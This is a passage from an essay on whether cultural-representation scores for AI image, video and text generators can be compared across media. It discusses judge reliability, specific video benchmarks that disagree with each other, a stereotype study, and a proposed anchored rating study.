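The gap of 0.17 comes entirely from differences between the tests, with 0.05 due to the intercepts and 0.12 to the loadings. The video generator would need a quality of about 0.84 to match the image generator's score of 0.64. If the quality of both generators improved from 0.6 to 0.8, the image score would rise by 0.18 and the video score by only 0.14.

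An unreliable judge is enough to cause such differences, because its errors move every score towards 50%. If it is right about each criterion with probability *a*, the intercept is 1 − *a* and the loading is 2*a* − 1. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time about pictures but 67% of the time about movement. When 60% of the criteria are truly met in both media, the scores are 59% for pictures and 53% for video. When only 30% are met, the scores are 32% and 43%, so video seems better.

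Scores from *CultureVidBench* provide a real example of two scales within one medium. People and a model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both scored seven video generators on cultural elements. A straight line through the seven pairs of published averages is approximately:

Gemini's score = 0.05 + 1.15 × people's score

If an evaluator used human raters for pictures and Gemini for video, a video that human raters would score 0.60 would therefore get about 0.74. This estimate is approximate because human raters scored only some of the clips. The gap also depends on the criterion. Gemini scored the generator Wan 2.2 at 0.909 on whether the right people appeared in the clip, while human raters scored it at 0.579.

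Even the way ratings group together can differ between countries. Spanio and colleagues played AI-generated music to listeners in three countries and examined which of the 12 ratings rose and fell together. In Argentina, "sweet", "salty" and "happy" formed one group, while in Italy "sweet" stood almost alone. The team compared these groupings using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when they are identical. Researchers usually treat them as equivalent only above 0.95. The coefficient was 0.78 for Japan and Italy, 0.61 for Japan and Argentina, and 0.46 for Argentina and Italy. The analysis was exploratory and not a formal test of invariance, but an average of the "sweet", "salty" and "happy" ratings would probably mean something different in each country.

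### A new task in the same medium

Moving from still images to video changes the outputs, the criteria and often the judges at the same time. In *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2025) kept the medium fixed and changed the task, studying both still images that models generated from a prompt and images that models edited.

Both parts covered China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States, with the same 36 subjects, such as landmarks, snacks, and brides and grooms. Both used five model families, but only one used the same model for generation and editing. In the main editing test, a model received a generated picture and an instruction to make it represent, for example, a traditional house in Kenya. It then repeated the edit on its own output, for five edits in total.

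Reviewers from each country saw the original image beside the results of the first, third and fifth edits. They rated each image from 1 to 5 for image quality and for cultural representation, and the team averaged the two ratings. The average fell sharply as the edits continued, while CLIPScore stayed flat or rose slightly.

The reviewers' ratings are comparable across the two tasks. The same people rated generated and edited pictures of the same subject, side by side and on the same scale, so stricter judges can't explain why the ratings fell. It is less certain which quality declined, because the average includes image quality, and repeated editing may just have made the pictures uglier. CLIPScore isn't comparable across the tasks. It didn't fall, as it would have if it measured what the reviewers judged, with the same intercept and loading throughout.

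Much of the generation study reports similarities rather than reviewers' ratings out of 5. The team grouped pictures by their CLIP embeddings and calculated how similar the countries were. Pictures from prompts that named no country were closest to American ones, with a similarity of 0.89. Using the same countries and subjects made the two studies easier to read together, but a similarity still can't be compared directly with a rating.

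The team also built a cultural metric that retrieves text from Wikipedia and asks a model yes-or-no questions about the picture. It chose the same best picture as the reviewers 73.8% of the time and the same worst picture 83.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four. However, reviewers tended to prefer the unedited picture, so a rule that always called the original best and the fifth edit worst might do about as well. The metric should have to beat that rule. In the version published in 2026, Seo and colleagues call their human evaluation "intentionally minimal" because its main purpose was to see whether existing metrics could replace people.

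### Two video tests that disagree

Two tests can rank two generators in opposite orders even when the medium and the task stay the same. *CultureScore* gives 56.8% to Wan 2.2 and about 51% to Veo 3.1 Fast. In *CultureVidBench*, people gave Veo 0.766 and Wan 0.485 on cultural elements. The sizes of these gaps aren't comparable, because one test counts "yes" answers and the other rescales marks from 1 to 5.

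*CultureScore* ran Veo on only 96 of its 981 scenes, so an unlucky selection could have lowered Veo's score. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Veo and Wan, because Wan scored higher in nine of the ten countries, all but Poland. If the two generators were equally good and each country were a coin toss, Wan would lead in nine or more about 1% of the time.

Wan's lead comes from the questions about people's appearance and the setting, where it was nine to ten points ahead, but Veo was slightly ahead on behaviour. A generator scores higher on the questions if it reproduces details from the long prompts. When the generators received only the short prompts, Wan's lead shrank from about six points to three.

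The scenes also differ in how culturally specific they are. Only about half of the *CultureScore* scenes are distinctive of one country, while every *CultureVidBench* prompt features a particular cultural element, such as shogi or a wedding tea ceremony. A generator that depicts such elements well has more chances to show it on *CultureVidBench*.

*CultureScore* uses Qwen3-VL-235B as its judge. *CultureVidBench* used a smaller model from the same family to give marks from 1 to 5, and that model also distinguished the commercial generators, including Veo, from the open ones, including Wan. Qwen judges therefore don't seem to favour Wan on every kind of question. *CultureScore* also had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer its questions, and the two judges agreed on about 82% of the answers. The agreement is reassuring, but they disagreed on about 18%, which is three times the gap between the generators,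 so a different judge might still reverse the order.

Veo's clips lasted four seconds in *CultureScore* and six in *CultureVidBench*, so Veo had more time in *CultureVidBench* to show what people expected. Its soundtracks may also have improved the *CultureVidBench* raters' opinion of its clips, since Wan's clips are silent. But the residents in the *CultureScore* study preferred Veo even without sound.

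The main conflict is therefore between one automatic score and the human ratings in both studies. The detailed questions behind that score seem the most likely cause, and each team could test this by scoring the other's clips with its own method. If Veo led on both sets of clips when people rated cultural elements, and trailed on both when a model answered the detailed questions, the scoring method would explain the conflict.

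People's ratings of cultural elements may partly reflect visual quality. In the published averages from *CultureVidBench*, the seven generators rank in almost the same order on both (Spearman's correlation is 0.86). Either the better generators are better at both, or attractive clips also seem more faithful to raters.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses a method that could help here. Among other things, it tests whether, across 56 benchmarks, those with the same scoring format rank models more similarly than those meant to measure the same concept. By the same logic, if a cultural video test measures culture, it should rank systems more like a cultural image test does than like a test of video quality does. A fair check would need some generators that make beautiful but culturally poor videos and some that do the reverse.

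### What matched prompts can reveal

Giving the same requests to systems in several media removes one source of differences between their scores. Park, Min and colleagues (2026) did this for three visual formats in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*. They took 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, from a test of bias in text, and asked six image generators for a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic.

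Each prompt describes two people without specifying which one has a trait or suffers an outcome. An annotator recorded whether the picture followed the stereotype, went against it or stayed neutral. On average across the four commercial models, 25.9% of the photos followed the stereotype. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics.

Park and colleagues conclude that narrative formats amplify stereotypes, but the neutral pictures suggest a different explanation. The table shows results for Google's Nano Banana 2 with English prompts. The second and last columns of figures are calculated from the published shares.

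| Format | Followed the stereotype | Went against it | Neutral | Share of non-neutral pictures that followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 17% | 10% | 72% | 63% |
| Storyboard | 35% | 23% | 42% | 60% |
| Comic | 45% | 36% | 19% | 55% |

A comic has to tell what happened, so it leaves the matter open much less often than a photo does. Among images that did not leave it open, comics were no more likely than photos to show the stereotype (55% against 63%). The difference may be chance, since only about 19 photos were in this group. A larger number of stereotyped comics can still do more harm, but it doesn't show that the model is more biased when it draws comics. Evaluators who compare cultural stereotypes in pictures and stories should also report how often each medium left the matter open.

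Unified multimodal models allow a closer comparison because the same model produces both text and images. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) tested nine of them on questions that could be answered in either form and found a persistent gap between the two. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports that a model made over seven times as many factual errors when describing well-known artworks, such as film posters, as when drawing them.

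Neither study concerns cultural representation. The second result is also the opposite of the result for the African stories about diabetes, where community members rejected a larger share of the picture regions than of the text passages, so it would be unwise to assume that one medium is always worse. A comparison of errors is also fairer if the evaluator checks the same fixed list of details in both media.

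Nayak and colleagues' picture prompts come close to a matched cultural set, since *CultureScore* adapted almost all of them for video. But the two studies used different generators and mostly different kinds of judge. The same prompt also isn't equally difficult in every medium. Nayak and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe "visually observable" scenes in under 15 words, which suits a picture better than a song.

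There doesn't yet seem to be a study that gives the same cultural prompts to text, image, video and audio systems and has the same community judge all the outputs.

### A study that could test comparability

Such a study could start with pictures, short silent clips and paragraphs for one community. It could then add sound recordings of occasions that people recognise by ear.

1. Community members write 40 prompts about occasions that all three media can portray, such as the start of a boat race.
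2. For each prompt, they choose a photograph, a clip and a paragraph made by people, all of which they consider right. The team makes a flawed copy of each with the same serious mistakes.
3. Two generators in each medium respond to every prompt. Together with the genuine and flawed examples, this makes 480 items.
4. Raters answer several questions that are worded identically for every medium, such as whether the scene belongs to their community or to a neighbouring one. These shared questions are called anchor items. Other questions can cover things like movement or wording.
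5. Six people rate each item. Nobody sees the same prompt in two media, because a picture could reveal what a vague paragraph was supposed to mean.

With 30 raters, each person would judge 96 items, which takes just over an hour and a half at a minute per item.

The genuine and flawed examples give the scales two common points:

adjusted score = (generator's score − flawed score) / (genuine score − flawed score)

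In the invented example, suppose the flawed examples have a quality of 0 and the genuine ones a quality of 1. On the image test, the flawed examples would score 0.10 and the genuine ones 1.00. On the video test, they would score 0.05 and 0.75. The adjusted scores are then (0.64 − 0.10) / (1.00 − 0.10) = 0.6 for images and (0.47 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05) = 0.6 for video, so the false gap between 0.64 and 0.47 disappears.

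This works only if scores rise in a straight line and the examples are equally good or bad in each medium. Whether the second condition holds is a cultural judgement. A wrong dish may ruin a photograph of a meal but hardly matter in a paragraph that mentions it once, so the community should discuss the examples before anyone rates them.

The anchor items need checking too. If pictures and clips have similar overall scores but one question consistently gets lower marks for clips, that question doesn't work the same way in both media and can't serve as an anchor. The team can then fit the straight-line model three times, first requiring only the same structure in both media, then adding equal loadings, then adding equal intercepts. If a requirement makes the model fit clearly worse, that level of invariance fails. With only 160 items per medium, the test could miss small differences.

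All this requires scores for each question, not just averages. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits one statistical model to scores from many benchmarks. It uses averages because results for individual questions are often unavailable, and acknowledges that it therefore doesn't verify some desirable invariance properties.

The team should also report agreement between raters separately for each medium. In *CultureVidBench*, the average correlation between raters was 0.69 for cultural elements and 0.58 for sound. Even if the two qualities were perfectly related, one person's marks for cultural elements would correlate with another's marks for sound at only about √(0.69 × 0.58) = 0.63. A weak correlation between media may therefore come from noisy ratings. The team should analyze each country separately too. *CultureVidBench* calculated its correlations within each country before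 averaging them, because raters in different countries may use the scale differently.

### The case against comparable scores

A supporter of thick evaluation could reject comparing scores across modalities at all, because the equation assumes that quality is a fixed quantity that exists before anybody judges it. The workshops held by Qadri and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. Participants stressed that there was no objective ideal of representation. One Pakistani participant expected officials and ambassadors to want flattering pictures of the country, "but we want to have stray cats" and electricity poles. An Indian participant found it hard to say whether a picture of the festival Ganesh Chaturthi was successful, because celebrations are huge in Mumbai and can be quiet in Bangalore.

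Participants' goals also changed as they talked, so a group that discusses pictures first may judge video by a different standard. Discussion improves the second evaluation but makes its scores harder to compare with the first. An evaluator could avoid this problem by keeping raters apart, but would then lose the discussion that makes the evaluation thick.

Qadri and colleagues don't hold the strongest version of this view, which is that thick evaluations should produce reasons and never aim at comparable scores. They want communities to help construct metrics, and they mention a drawback of earlier work, that inconsistent definitions of representation make different approaches difficult to compare.

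The objection is persuasive when the goal is to improve a generator, because a developer needs to know the reasons for a score more than the score itself. It is less helpful to a teacher choosing between generated pictures and clips for a lesson on Ganesh Chaturthi. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* suggests a middle position by accepting that a ranking can be useful even when the scores behind it aren't true measurements.

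The teacher could show people who celebrate the festival a generated picture and a generated clip, and ask which they would rather show the class, and why. People may like films more than photographs, so the teacher could also ask them to choose between a real photograph and a real film. If 70% prefer the real film but only 40% prefer the generated clip, the video generator has probably lost more of what they value than the image generator has. The result applies only to that group and that lesson, but the comparison doesn't require a common scale or agreement about the ideal picture.
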